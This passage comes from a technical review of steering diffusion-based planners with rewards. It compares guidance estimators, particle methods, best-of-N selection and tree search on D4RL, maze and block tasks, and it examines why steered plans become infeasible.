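Lee and Choi then claim that δ has a positive mean by Jensen's inequality. But the first term of δ averages exactly 1, so the mean is 1 − E[J], which is negative whenever the average reward is above 1. The sign can't matter anyway, because adding 10 to every reward lowers the mean of δ by 10 and leaves both gradients unchanged.

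The factor √d appears because the noise vector ε has a length of about √d. But E[δε] averages vectors that point in many directions and largely cancel. Along any single direction, ε has a variance of 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap is at most the standard deviation of δ divided by σᵢ. If the reward stays within a fixed range, this bound doesn't grow with d. Lee and Choi assert that one can choose τⁱ so that δ stays aligned with ε, but don't prove it.

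For some rewards, the gap between the squared-error gradient and the exact one grows as √d. With a standard Gaussian prior and J = −½‖τ⁰‖², for example, the squared-error gradient is −aᵢ²τⁱ and the exact one is −aᵢ²τⁱ/(1 + σᵢ²). Their difference is proportional to ‖τⁱ‖, which is typically about √d. But the exact gradient grows just as fast, so the squared-error gradient is too large by a factor of 1 + σᵢ², which doesn't depend on d and never exceeds 2.

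Long plans may still be harder to steer accurately, because a reward summed over many time steps can vary more between possible plans, and the expansion in α shows that the error comes from this variation. But that argument depends on the reward, not on the number of entries in the plan. The case for Lee and Choi's remedy, projecting steered plans back towards recorded ones, therefore rests on their experiments.

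### Learning the exact guide

The average inside Gᵢ runs over every clean plan that could have produced a given noisy one. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, identifies approximating this kind of average as the main computational bottleneck in steering a diffusion model towards a measurement.

In principle, an engineer could train a network by least squares to predict exp(αJ) instead of J and take the logarithm of its output. The difficulty is numerical. If αJ ranges from 0 to 20, the targets range from 1 to about 500 million, and a few plans dominate the training. Lu and colleagues' method, contrastive energy prediction, compares plans with one another instead. A training step works as follows:

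1. Draw K recorded plans and add the same level of noise to each.
2. Give each plan a target share, exp(αJ) divided by the sum of exp(αJ) over the K plans.
3. Have the network f score each noisy plan, and convert the scores to predicted shares in the same way, as exp(f) divided by its sum.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy between the target shares and the predicted ones.

With K = 4 and rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 0 at α = 1, the target shares are 0.87 for the best plan and 0.04 for each of the others. The network receives only the noisy versions, so here it has to average exp(αJ) over the clean plans that could lie behind each one. Lu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and network capacity, the gradient of f equals the exact guide's gradient. The proof applies to a version that weights each plan by exp(αJ) without dividing by the sum. Dividing keeps training stable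 but introduces a bias, which shrinks as K grows.

The method adds little extra work for a planner that already needs a return predictor, since it mainly changes the loss. But the scale α is now part of the training targets, and because Gᵢ isn't proportional to α, multiplying the trained guide by another factor at sampling time makes it inexact again.

The experimental evidence is indirect. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Lu and colleagues report an average score of 86.6, against 75.3 for Diffuser. But their system steers single actions instead of whole plans and estimates future reward differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the guide. Their system also has only one recorded action for each state, so it must generate the K alternatives with a learned model. In a two-dimensional test with a known correct distribution, their guide matched that distribution better than the squared-error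 and clean-estimate guides did, especially with strong steering. Feng and colleagues' flow-matching experiments are a closer comparison because they changed only the guidance and kept the same planner. Estimating the exact guidance from sampled plans scored three to four points higher than using a gradient through the network, so accuracy may help a little on these tasks.

*Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) reweights the training samples and trains a new denoiser on them instead of using a guide. A planner built this way would need retraining for every new reward.

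### Using the clean estimate

Diffusion posterior sampling, a method from image restoration, needs no trained guide. Like the pedestrian model in *Trace and Pace*, it evaluates J on the clean estimate, and it requires a backward pass at every step. Using the clean estimate replaces log E[exp(αJ(τ⁰))] with αJ(E[τ⁰]), the reward of the average plan scaled by α.

For a linear reward, the reward of the average plan equals the average reward, so the clean estimate gives the same guide as a perfect return predictor, with the same errors. Curved rewards add a further error. Suppose the guide in the pillar example penalises distance from the centre line, with J = −x². Every recorded route passes one metre from the centre, so every finished plan has J = −1 and the exact guide has zero gradient. But the clean estimate can lie anywhere between the routes, and its reward is highest at the pillar. At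 x = 0.2, with aᵢ = 0.8 and σᵢ = 0.6, the guide's gradient is −1.53 and the prior's score is only +0.37, so at α = 1 the sampler pushes the plan towards the pillar. Close to the centre line, the guide outweighs the prior at every noise level. A sampler that adds no fresh noise can therefore steer a plan that starts near the middle into the pillar.

### Correcting the guide with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct an inexact guide. The sampler denoises N plans, called particles, side by side. It keeps a weight for each particle, starting at exp(G(τᴺ)), where G is any available guide, such as α times a return predictor. After each denoising step it multiplies the weight by

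exp(G(τⁱ⁻¹) − G(τⁱ)) × p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) / p_steered(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ)

The ratio of probabilities corrects for the shift the guide introduced. The sampler occasionally resamples by copying particles with high weights, dropping those with low weights and making the weights equal again. At the last step, the true αJ(τ⁰) replaces G. When the factors are multiplied, the intermediate values of G cancel and only the true reward remains. The guide therefore affects the method's efficiency, but not the distribution it approaches as N grows.

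With few particles, the correction can fail. If the better plan has a prior probability of 1% and the sampler doesn't steer the particles or resample until the end, all ten particles in a run miss that plan about 90% of the time, and weighting can't recover it. A better guide helps by steering more particles toward good plans. A poor guide can make the sampler discard a particle early, even though it would have become a good plan.

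Resampling also reduces variety. Suppose one of ten particles has J = 3 and the others have J = 0. The best one receives 69% of the weight at α = 1 and 98% at α = 2, where the ten plans become nearly all copies of it. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that the probability of any other candidate surviving falls to zero as the steering grows stronger. This may not matter for a planner that executes only one plan, but the copies no longer represent the tilted distribution. Resampling also takes N times the computation of generating a single plan, and Lee and Choi describe efficiency with a limited number of samples as a significant challenge for these methods.

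### Rewards for which no fast method exists

A cleverer algorithm can't be both fast and accurate for every prior and reward. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, studied the reward

J(τ) = −‖Aτ − y‖² / (2β²)

which penalises the distance between m measured quantities Aτ and their required values y. A planner's penalty for missing a waypoint or a goal often has this form. They proved that for some priors, every algorithm needs more than polynomial time to sample from the tilted distribution even approximately, although unsteered sampling is fast.

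The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is a basic assumption of cryptography. If the prior is over pairs (s, f(s)), where f is such a function, unsteered sampling is easy because the sampler can choose s at random and compute f(s). But if the reward favors a particular value of f(s), the sampler must find an s that produces it, which means inverting f. Gupta and colleagues encoded the pairs so that a network of moderate size can represent the scores accurately, so the difficulty isn't merely that the prior is hard to learn.

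The result also applies to particle methods, which in general need more than a polynomial number of particles. The simplest accurate method is rejection sampling, which draws unsteered plans until one meets every requirement. If there are m independent requirements and each holds in one plan out of ten, this takes about 10ᵐ plans. Gupta and colleagues showed that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method can do much better than rejection sampling in the worst case.

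Linear rewards are an exception. For J(τ) = b·τ, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, derived the exact steered score in closed form:

∇ log p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = αb/aᵢ + sᵢ(τⁱ + (σᵢ²/aᵢ) αb)

The sampler evaluates the original network at a shifted plan and adds a constant vector. It needs no return predictor, backward pass or particles. Average forward speed is a linear reward if the plan stores speed, so the formula could be useful for locomotion. But the shift is large early in sampling. When aᵢ = 0.1 and an entry of αb is 0.5, the matching entry of the plan moves by 4.95. That is about five standard deviations of the noisy data, and almost no training examples lie that far out. Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores and leave the effect of network errors open.

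Only some quadratic rewards are tractable. The reward J = ½(v·τ)², which favors large values of a single weighted sum, is tractable because exp(½u²) is the average of exp(zu) over a standard Gaussian z. The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, each of which the sampler can handle. A penalty on the same sum, J = −(v·τ)², has no such decomposition. Moitra and colleagues proved it intractable by a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of integers splits into two groups with equal totals. Their prior assigns each integer to a group at random, and their reward penalizes the difference between the totals. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on such splits, so a fast sampler would solve the problem. The proof needs extremely large penalties, and it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time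 is polynomial in the penalty's size.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extended the tractable class to convex rewards that depend on only a few combinations of the plan's entries, with a running time that grows exponentially with the number of combinations. This reverses the usual situation in optimisation, where concave rewards, such as closeness to a target, are easy to maximise.

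These are worst-case results, and recordings of walking or driving are unlikely to contain a code-breaking problem. Moitra and colleagues also cite efficient algorithms for the same kind of penalty under extra conditions, such as a prior that is locally log-concave (roughly, having a single peak within each neighbourhood). Still, the hardness proofs mean that no method can guarantee fast, accurate sampling from the tilted distribution without relying on some property of the prior or the reward.

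Changing the target can make the problem easier. The same three researchers considered using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move, as the measure of closeness to the prior. The best strategy is then to draw an unsteered sample and move it to a nearby point with a higher reward, which is tractable for concave rewards. In their one-dimensional example, the prior has two equal groups of samples centred at −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The tilted distribution keeps both groups and puts about 89% of its samples in the right-hand one. The Wasserstein version moves each sample x to 1 + x/2, which centres the left-hand group at 0, where the prior's density is about 3% of its peak. If the two groups were routes on either side of a pillar, this shift would make half of the plans run into the pillar.

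## Does gradient guidance beat sampling many plans and picking the best?

On the published evidence, gradient guidance usually does not beat sampling many plans and picking the best (best-of-N selection). In the most careful comparison, best-of-N scored higher on mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand, but it generated 50 plans for each one that guidance generated. Gradient guidance should have the advantage when good plans are so rare under the prior that random sampling won't find them. Several of the strongest results come from planners that use both methods.

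### What Diffuser's scores show

Janner and colleagues mainly tested Diffuser with reward gradients on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where they report an average score of 77.5. Two standard offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, CQL and IQL, averaged 77.6 and 77.0, and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, averaged 51.9. Diffuser therefore matched algorithms that train a policy for one reward, and it also allows the reward to be changed later.

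Diffuser's average gain over behaviour cloning was larger on the medium-replay datasets, which mix good and bad behaviour (67.3 against 26.9), than on the medium datasets (65.6 against 56.9). On HalfCheetah it hardly gained at all: it scored 42.8 against 42.6 on medium and 37.7 against 36.6 on medium-replay. Janner and colleagues give no locomotion score for Diffuser without guidance, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from the gradient and how much from the planner. Feng and colleagues' unguided flow planners averaged about 55, close to behaviour cloning, which suggests that most of the gain comes from guidance.

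Diffuser reached the goals in Maze2D by inpainting them, so its average score of 119.5 is not evidence for reward gradients. The maze results do suggest that sampling many candidates is of little use unless the prior they are drawn from already contains sensible routes. MPPI, a conventional optimiser that tries many random action sequences and averages them with more weight on the better ones, scored only 16.2 on the same mazes, even though it used the true dynamics.

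### How best-of-N selection works

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, built a planner around best-of-N selection. (This is a different team from the one behind contrastive energy prediction.) They train three networks on the recordings: a planner that generates future states, an inverse dynamics model, and a critic that predicts the total future reward of a plan. The system then acts as follows:

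1. Observe the current state s.
2. Sample N plans without steering, fixing the first state of each at s.
3. Score every finished plan with the critic.
4. Keep the plan with the highest score and discard the rest.
5. Use the inverse dynamics model to find the action that leads from s to the next state in that plan.
6. Execute the action and start again.

When a planner samples many plans and picks the best, the critic scores only finished plans, so it needs no training on noisy ones. This avoids the errors that arise when a guide scores a partly denoised plan. The critic also needs less training. Lu and colleagues trained critics on clean plans for 200,000 steps and critics on noisy plans for a million.

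Selection changes the prior in a simple way. Let F(J) be the fraction of the prior's plans that score below J. If no two plans tie, the selected plan has the density

N · F(J(τ))ᴺ⁻¹ · p(τ)

Selection depends only on how the plans rank, so doubling every reward doesn't change which plan is chosen, and there is no guide scale to tune. Because F never exceeds 1, selection can make a plan at most N times as likely as it was under the prior, while the tilted distribution has no such limit. If artefacts make up 0.1% of the prior's plans, they make up at most 5% of the plans selected with N = 50, however high their critic scores are.

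### The controlled comparison

Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated over 6,000 models. After finding the best overall design, they changed one component at a time, including the steering method. They tuned gradient guidance separately for each task, with scales from 0.001 to 10. For classifier-free guidance, they tuned both the strength and the target return. They didn't tune selection this way and used 50 plans by default, so the tuning favoured the two guidance methods.

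Lu and colleagues also varied the stride, the number of time steps between consecutive states in a plan. A planner with a stride of 25 stores every 25th state, so it can plan much further ahead with an array of the same size. The table gives each method's average at its best stride, except on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, where they compared the steering methods at one setting.

| Tasks | One unsteered plan | Gradient guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Best-of-N selection |
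|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adroit | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

Selection beat gradient guidance in all four groups. Gradient guidance clearly worked on Maze2D, where this planner did not inpaint the goal, and added 54 to 84 points to the unsteered score, depending on the stride. It had little effect elsewhere, adding at most 9 points on AntMaze and changing the Kitchen score by anywhere from -3 to +8 points.

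Classifier-free guidance did best on Kitchen. Lu and colleagues point out that the Maze2D and AntMaze recordings contain many near-optimal trajectories, while most of those in Kitchen are poor. They propose that selection does better when the recordings contain enough good behaviour. The Adroit results partly test this, because each of the four tasks has an expert dataset and a weaker one, half of which was generated by an imitation policy. Selection averages 115.4 on the expert data, compared with 111.7 for classifier-free guidance, and the two are about equal on the weaker data, at 23.6 and 23.8. This fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small and vary a lot between tasks.

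Selection can also do worse than no steering. On AntMaze with a stride of 5, it averaged 29.6, while a single unsteered plan averaged 41.4 and gradient guidance averaged 41.5. On one of the large mazes, selection scored 2.6 and the unsteered plan scored 16.8. Picking the best of 50 plans should do at least as well as taking the first, so either the critic scored bad plans highly or the agent switched between different plans so often that it followed none of them. With a stride of 1, selection was again slightly worse than no steering, at 57.8 against 59.6, and gradient guidance did best with 66.6. Comparing selection with a single unsteered plan would therefore be a sensible check before relying on the critic.

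Lu and colleagues' complete system scores 83.2 on AntMaze, against 13.3 for Diffuser, but little of this difference comes from the steering method, because their planner already scores 68.3 with one unsteered plan. How the system obtains its actions matters far more. When they had the planner generate states and actions together, as Diffuser does, the score with selection fell from 83.2 to 11.3 at the same stride. Replacing their transformer with the kind of network Diffuser uses lowered the score only to 75.9.

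The comparison also gives selection more computation. Sampling 50 plans with 20 denoising steps each takes 1,000 passes through the planning network per decision, while a guided plan takes 20 passes and 20 gradients of the critic. If one gradient takes about as much computation as three passes through a network of similar size, selection uses roughly twelve times as much computation as guidance. A graphics card can denoise the 50 plans in parallel, so the delay may grow much less than that, but a small onboard computer may not be able to.

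The steering comparison leaves out the locomotion tasks, on which Janner and colleagues used reward gradients. Lu and colleagues' planner averages 83.5 on these tasks, while a diffusion policy, which generates only the next action, averages 89.1 in the strongest result they cite. Lu and colleagues suggest that running faster requires little looking ahead. If so, these tasks are a poor test of any method for steering whole plans.

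### When good plans are too rare

Selection must fail when none of the N samples is good. If an unsteered plan is good with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent plans is good is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

| Share of good plans under the prior | Chance with N = 20 | Chance with N = 50 | Plans needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.8% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 299 |
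| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

For small q, a 95% chance of choosing a good plan requires sampling about 3/q plans. The formula assumes that the critic scores good plans above all others. If the critic instead gives its top scores to a flawed kind of plan that makes up 1% of the prior, the same formula with q = 0.01 gives the chance of choosing a flawed plan, and that chance rises with N.

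Gradient guidance can reach much rarer plans than picking the best of many samples, because it changes many entries at once. Suppose 25 entries of a plan vary independently under the prior, each following a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is their sum. Picking the best of 50 plans raises this sum by about 11 on average, or 0.45 per entry. Gradient guidance with α = 1 raises every entry by 1 and the sum by 25. Only about one in 3.5 million unsteered plans has a sum that far above average. With more entries, the gain per entry from selection shrinks, while the gain per entry from guidance stays the same.

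Recorded behaviour is more constrained than this example. A robot's joints can't all move independently, so a gradient that changes every entry in a plan may produce one that no robot can carry out. Selection also benefits from replanning, because a planner that starts again after each action only needs a plan whose next move is better than usual. This may be why 50 samples were enough in mazes where a complete, near-optimal route is presumably much rarer than one in 50.

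### When gradients stall

A gradient only describes how the reward changes close to the current plan. If the reward has several peaks, following the gradient can lead to a low one. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* includes a task designed to cause this, in which a robot arm has to place blocks at the better of two locations. The guide function depends on a block's distances to the worse location, to a point between the two, and to the better location:

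J = −(d_worse − 1.5 d_between + 2 d_better)

(The printed formula lacks the brackets, and without them the worse location would score higher.) On a straight line with the worse location at 0 and the better one at 4, the point between them lies at 3. J falls from −3.5 at the worse location to −5 at position 3, then rises to −2.5 at the better location. The gradient points toward the worse location along three-quarters of the line. A planner that follows it will usually put the block there, whereas one that scores finished plans only needs a sample that ends near position 4.

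Some rewards have no useful gradient. In a second task, an agent must pick up gold somewhere in a maze before going to its goal. A reward of 1 for touching the gold and 0 otherwise is flat almost everywhere. The distance between the gold and the nearest state in the plan is more informative, but its gradient moves only that one state. The paper instead uses the sum of all the states' distances to the gold for steering, which pulls the entire plan towards the gold, including the part that should be heading for the goal. Picking the best of many sampled plans doesn't require a gradient, so it can use the nearest state's distance directly.

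The exact guide would account for a distant peak, and a return predictor trained on noisy plans partly does so. The tree-guided planner is designed to work without such training.

### Combining gradients with selection

The Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner, or TDP, first generates a varied set of plans and then improves each of them with gradients. It works with a planner that someone has already trained:

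1. Sort the features of the state into those that affect the guide function and those that don't, by checking which have a gradient of zero. In block stacking, the block positions affect the guide and the robot's joint angles do not.
2. Denoise a batch of "parent" plans together. A repulsive term pushes their unaffected features apart, so the parents differ from one another. The guide's gradient can also steer the affected features at this stage.
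3. Pick a random time step in each parent, keep everything before it, add a moderate amount of noise to the rest and denoise again with gradient guidance. This produces one "child" per parent.
4. Score all parents and children with the guide function and execute the best plan.

The parents give the gradient many different starting points. If one of them lies on the slope of the highest peak, the gradient can move its child up that peak, and selection will pick that child. The second round of denoising can also repair parents that the repulsion made impossible to execute.

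The paper supports this design with a proposition about a reward with two peaks, a narrow one among the recorded plans and a wide one away from them. According to the proposition, guidance that starts from pure noise ends at the wide peak, while guidance that starts from an unsteered plan with a little noise added reaches the narrow one. The proof of the second claim has a gap because, for a plan among the recorded ones, it ignores the wide peak's contribution to the gradient, which is the only part that would move the plan away from them. The case for TDP therefore depends on its experiments.

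The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and cover the gold task, three block tasks and a maze in which a four-legged robot has to visit four goals in order of priority. Diffuser generates one guided plan, and the other methods choose from several.

| Task | Diffuser | Selection | TDP, parents only | TDP without repulsion | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, fixed goal | 6.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 | 40.1 | 43.7 |
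| Gold, changing goal | 8.8 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Stacking blocks | 51.5 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Placing blocks at set targets | 21.3 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Choosing the better location | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Four goals, share reached | 1.5 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 66.1 |

The selection column probably shows the best of N plans that the gradient has already steered, rather than the best of N unsteered plans, because the paper lists this baseline among the guided methods. If so, the first two columns show the benefit of generating several guided plans instead of one, which is considerable on the gold task and very large on the four-goal maze.

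The children account for most of TDP's further gains. Without them, TDP does about as well as selection on the gold and block tasks. The repulsive term, the more unusual part of the method, adds between 0 and 4 points. On the task with two possible locations, a planner that always chose the worse one would score 50, because each block placed there earns half a point. Selection scored 35.7, so it often failed to deliver blocks to either location.

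The paper also tested other ways to improve on a single guided plan. AdaptDiffuser, which fine-tunes the planner on synthetic demonstrations, scored 36.2 on placing blocks, close to TDP, but only 39.7 on choosing the better location. A sampler that repeats each denoising step scored 36.2 on choosing the better location and gained nothing on the gold task, despite using four times the computation of selection. A method that merges similar states from many sampled plans scored lower than selection on the gold and four-goal tasks.

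The gold task compares the two methods at nearly equal computation. TDP generated 128 parents and 128 children, with the same number of denoising steps for each, and the selection baseline generated 256 plans. TDP's lead of 23 to 28 points is therefore good evidence that a second round of guidance uses computation better than more first-round samples do, at least for this kind of reward. On the task of choosing between two locations, planning took 18.3 seconds with TDP and 16.9 with selection, but the paper doesn't say how many plans each method generated in that time.

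The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. In block stacking, TDP led selection by 8 points with 18 samples but trailed it with 12 and with 24, so its average lead of about 1 point could easily be chance. In the four-goal maze, the lead depends on the number of samples:

| Samples | Selection | TDP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| 64 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| 128 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| 256 | 69.3 | 69.5 |

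Only the result at 64 samples shows a clear advantage, because the standard errors are nearly 4 points. At 256 samples the methods reach the same number of goals, and selection takes slightly fewer time steps per goal (481 versus 504).

### Searching over parts of a plan

Best-of-N selection discards a whole plan even if only its ending is bad. A tree search can keep the good beginning and try other endings. Suppose a plan has five parts, each with a one-in-five chance of being good. A complete plan is then good about once in 3,125 samples. A search that could recognise each good part and build on it would need only 25 samples of single parts on average. The particle method described earlier also reuses partly finished plans, but it can't return to one it has dropped.

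Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, divide a plan into a few consecutive subplans and make each one a node in a tree. In one experiment, they divide 500 time steps into five subplans. Their planner denoises earlier subplans faster than later ones, so the later ones can adapt to what comes before. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, move down the tree by choosing at each node the branch with the best balance between a high average reward and few previous visits.
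2. Expansion: generate a new subplan at the end of that branch, either with gradient guidance or without it.
3. Simulation: complete the rest of the plan quickly by skipping most of the denoising steps, and calculate the reward of the result.
4. Backpropagation: use this reward to update the average of every node along the branch.

In step 2, the search decides whether to guide each subplan. An unguided subplan follows recorded behaviour and may discover a detour, while a guided one heads for the goal. Using one guide scale for the whole plan requires a compromise between the two, but this search can guide some parts of the plan and not others. Yoon and colleagues note that it could also choose among several guidance strengths. The weak point is the simulation step, where fast completion is less accurate, so a promising beginning can receive a low reward because of a badly generated ending.

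Yoon and colleagues tested Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion on OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks that includes mazes and handling several cubes. They report that it outperformed other diffusion planners on long tasks and that its solutions improved with more computation. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* claims better results on the OGBench mazes, with success rates of 98% to 100%. It attributes them to looking several steps ahead, and describes Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion as optimising one step at a time. The one-step description doesn't fit the example with 500 time steps, where each node covers about 100 of them.

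## Why do steered plans turn out infeasible, and can such plans be caught?

A steered plan can be infeasible for three reasons. The reward gradient may push it off the data manifold, the thin region of plan space near which the recorded trajectories lie. The return predictor may overrate plans unlike any in its training data, so that its gradient leads towards them. Or the planner may produce infeasible plans even without steering. The clearest counts of infeasible plans come from mazes in which the planner probably used no reward gradient, although papers on generative planners often blame the gradient. Several methods detect or repair many of the plans that score well or look complete but can't be executed, though none removes them all.

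### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test is to switch the guide off by setting its scale α to 0, execute the sampled plans in a simulator and count the failures, which can only come from the planner. Repeating the count at larger α, with the same starting states and random noise, shows how many failures the gradient adds.

These counts don't show whether the gradient broke the plan or the return predictor misjudged it. Comparing predicted with executed return does. Write Ĵ for the return predictor, τ′ for the trajectory that results from executing the actions in plan τ, and R for the reward the system really earns. The shortfall splits into two parts:

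Ĵ(τ) − R(τ′) = [Ĵ(τ) − Ĵ(τ′)] + [Ĵ(τ′) − R(τ′)]

The first bracket is large when the system doesn't follow the plan, and the second is large when the predictor overestimates the reward of the executed trajectory. Suppose the predictor gives the plan a reward of 100, but the system receives only 40. If the predictor gives the executed trajectory 45, then 55 points of the 60-point gap come from an infeasible plan. If it gives that trajectory 95, then 55 points come from the predictor's error. Small errors grow quickly on an unstable body such as Hopper, so the comparison works best over a few time steps.

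Lee and Choi measured a one-step version of the first kind of error, the squared distance between the planned next state and the state the simulator reaches from the same state and action. Diffuser's error was about twice as large on the medium-replay datasets as on the medium ones for all three simulated bodies (0.829 against 0.395 on Walker2d, for example). The planner may fit the more varied medium-replay recordings less well. Without a matching run at α = 0, it is unclear how much of the error comes from the planner and how much from the guide.

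### Which gradients keep a plan near the data

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, assumed that the data lie in a flat subspace, so that every recorded plan is τ⁰ = Au, where u is a short vector and the columns of A are the few directions in which the recordings vary. Plans often have some structure of this kind. For example, if a plan stores a position and a speed at each step, every recorded position equals the previous one plus the speed times the step length. Directly adding the gradient of a reward for speed breaks this relation, because it raises the speeds without changing the positions.

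Their Proposition 1 covers the extreme case, a linear reward whose gradient g is perpendicular to the subspace. If the sampler adds g directly, with a strength above b₀ late in sampling, the average sample is displaced from the subspace by more than e^(−5/2) b₀ ≈ 0.08 b₀ times g.

Theorem 1 shows that taking the gradient through the clean estimate avoids this problem. With an exact score, the clean estimate always lies in the subspace and depends only on the noisy plan's component in that subspace. Differentiating through the denoising network therefore turns any reward gradient into a direction within the subspace. In the speed example, the resulting push raises the speeds and moves the positions to match. This holds only approximately for a trained network, but in a simulation with a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, samples strayed much less than with the direct gradient.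 These results are a good reason to spend the extra compute on the backward pass.

Proposition 1 doesn't apply directly to Diffuser, because it assumes an unusual noise schedule. Diffuser's last denoising step outputs the clean estimate with practically no shift from the guide, and an exact clean estimate lies in the subspace regardless of the earlier steps. A direct gradient can therefore leave a Diffuser plan outside the subspace only if it makes the network's estimate inexact, for instance by giving the network noisy plans unlike those it was trained on.

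When the training data lie in a flat subspace, an ideal return predictor trained on noisy plans also passes Guo and colleagues' test. The average reward it outputs depends only on the part of the noisy plan inside the subspace, so its gradient stays there. For such data, the gap between squared-error guidance and exact guidance, to which Lee and Choi attribute infeasible plans, can't push a plan out of the subspace, however large it is.

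But a plan can stay in the subspace and still be infeasible. In the pillar example, the smallest flat subspace containing both recorded routes also contains the path through the pillar, so a gradient that satisfies Theorem 1 can steer the plan into the pillar.

### How steering exploits errors

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that guidance can push samples too far toward high reward even when the reward function is simple and exactly right. Its example uses a Gaussian prior with variance s² and the reward J = −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a. The guidance uses a common approximation that replaces the average inside the exact guide with a single sampled outcome. Averaged over many small steps, its push equals the gradient of the average reward, the same gradient an ideal return predictor supplies.

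At αs² = 1, the tilted distribution's mean is two-thirds of the way from the prior's mean to a, and its variance is a third of the prior's. With the approximate guide, the mean lands 8% beyond a and the variance falls to 14% of the prior's. Using k sampled outcomes instead of one moves the result by at most a constant times √log k, so the improvement grows very slowly with k. Samples that are too similar would reveal this problem, but comparing predicted with executed return would not, because the reward is correct.

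Their remedy costs no extra computation. It replaces α with

α / (1 + 2αv)

where v is the remaining variance of the clean outcome given the current noisy sample. At αs² = 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength as the noise disappears. The formula is exact only for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions; elsewhere the engineer has to tune the assumed variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested it on Gaussian mixtures, a two-dimensional checkerboard and an image generator, so its value for plans is still open.

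*VaLoP* (2026) also finds that the usual estimates of the guide's gradient are least accurate at high noise, when sampling sets the coarse structure. It evaluates the guide one denoising step ahead, where less noise remains, and carries the gradient back to the current sample. A faster variant achieved the highest success rates on LIBERO and RoboCasa, two collections of simulated robot tasks. These results support correcting the guide early in sampling, but the tests used critic-guided policies and didn't measure how often plans exploit a faulty reward.

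Two experiments measure exploitation more directly, though they select among sampled plans instead of steering with a gradient. In the first, from *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, Balim, Li and Du (2026) trained a planner to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. A function they call the ranker scored the sampled plans and picked the best one. The success rate rose from 62% with one plan to 91% with eight, then fell to 66% with 64 plans. With more samples, the ranker was more likely to find a plan that scored highly but that the pendulum couldn't follow.

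The second experiment limited the torque of one ankle on the simulated Walker2d. The system's score fell from 77.6 on the undamaged body to 58.6 when it executed a single sampled plan, and to 51.0 when a ranker chose the plan with the highest predicted return. The ranker had learned its predictions on the undamaged body, and retraining it alone was enough to recover its performance. Much of the extra loss came from these predictions, whereas the fault in the pendulum experiment was mainly in the plans.

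### Infeasible plans without a reward gradient

Diffuser can produce infeasible plans even without a reward gradient. It uses only inpainting in the mazes, but when Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree*, sampled 64 plans for one maze, 5 contained infeasible moves, such as crossing a wall. (This team did not run the flow-matching experiments.)

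Lee and Choi ran a larger test in which they sampled plans for random pairs of start and goal and checked them for wall crossings. The planner received only the start and the goal. The reward gradient was almost certainly off, because they list guide scales for AntMaze and locomotion but none for these mazes. The test therefore measures the planner's own errors, although Lee and Choi presented it as evidence that inexact guidance drives plans off the manifold.

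It also counts failures strictly. A pair fails if any of its sampled plans crosses a wall, so the failure rate tends to rise with the number of plans even if the planner stays the same. In the large maze, 50% of pairs failed with 10 plans each, 62% with 20 and 66% with 30. (One figure caption calls this number the fraction of trajectories that cross walls, but that fraction wouldn't grow with more samples.)

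If every plan were equally likely to cross a wall, each would need a 6.7% chance of crossing for half the pairs to fail with 10 plans. The failure rate would then reach 75% with 20 plans and 88% with 30. The measured rates rise much more slowly, so the crossings must cluster in certain pairs. One possible reason is plan length. Lee and Choi used 256 time steps in the large maze, while Janner and colleagues used 384. When the goal is distant, a path through a wall may be the only one that fits within 256 steps.

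### Testing a plan by restoring it

A detector has to recognise a bad plan without executing it. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed a test that uses only the planner itself:

1. Take a finished plan and add heavy noise, nine-tenths of the way to pure noise.
2. Denoise it again with the planner.
3. Measure the distance between the original plan and the restored one.
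4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the distances.

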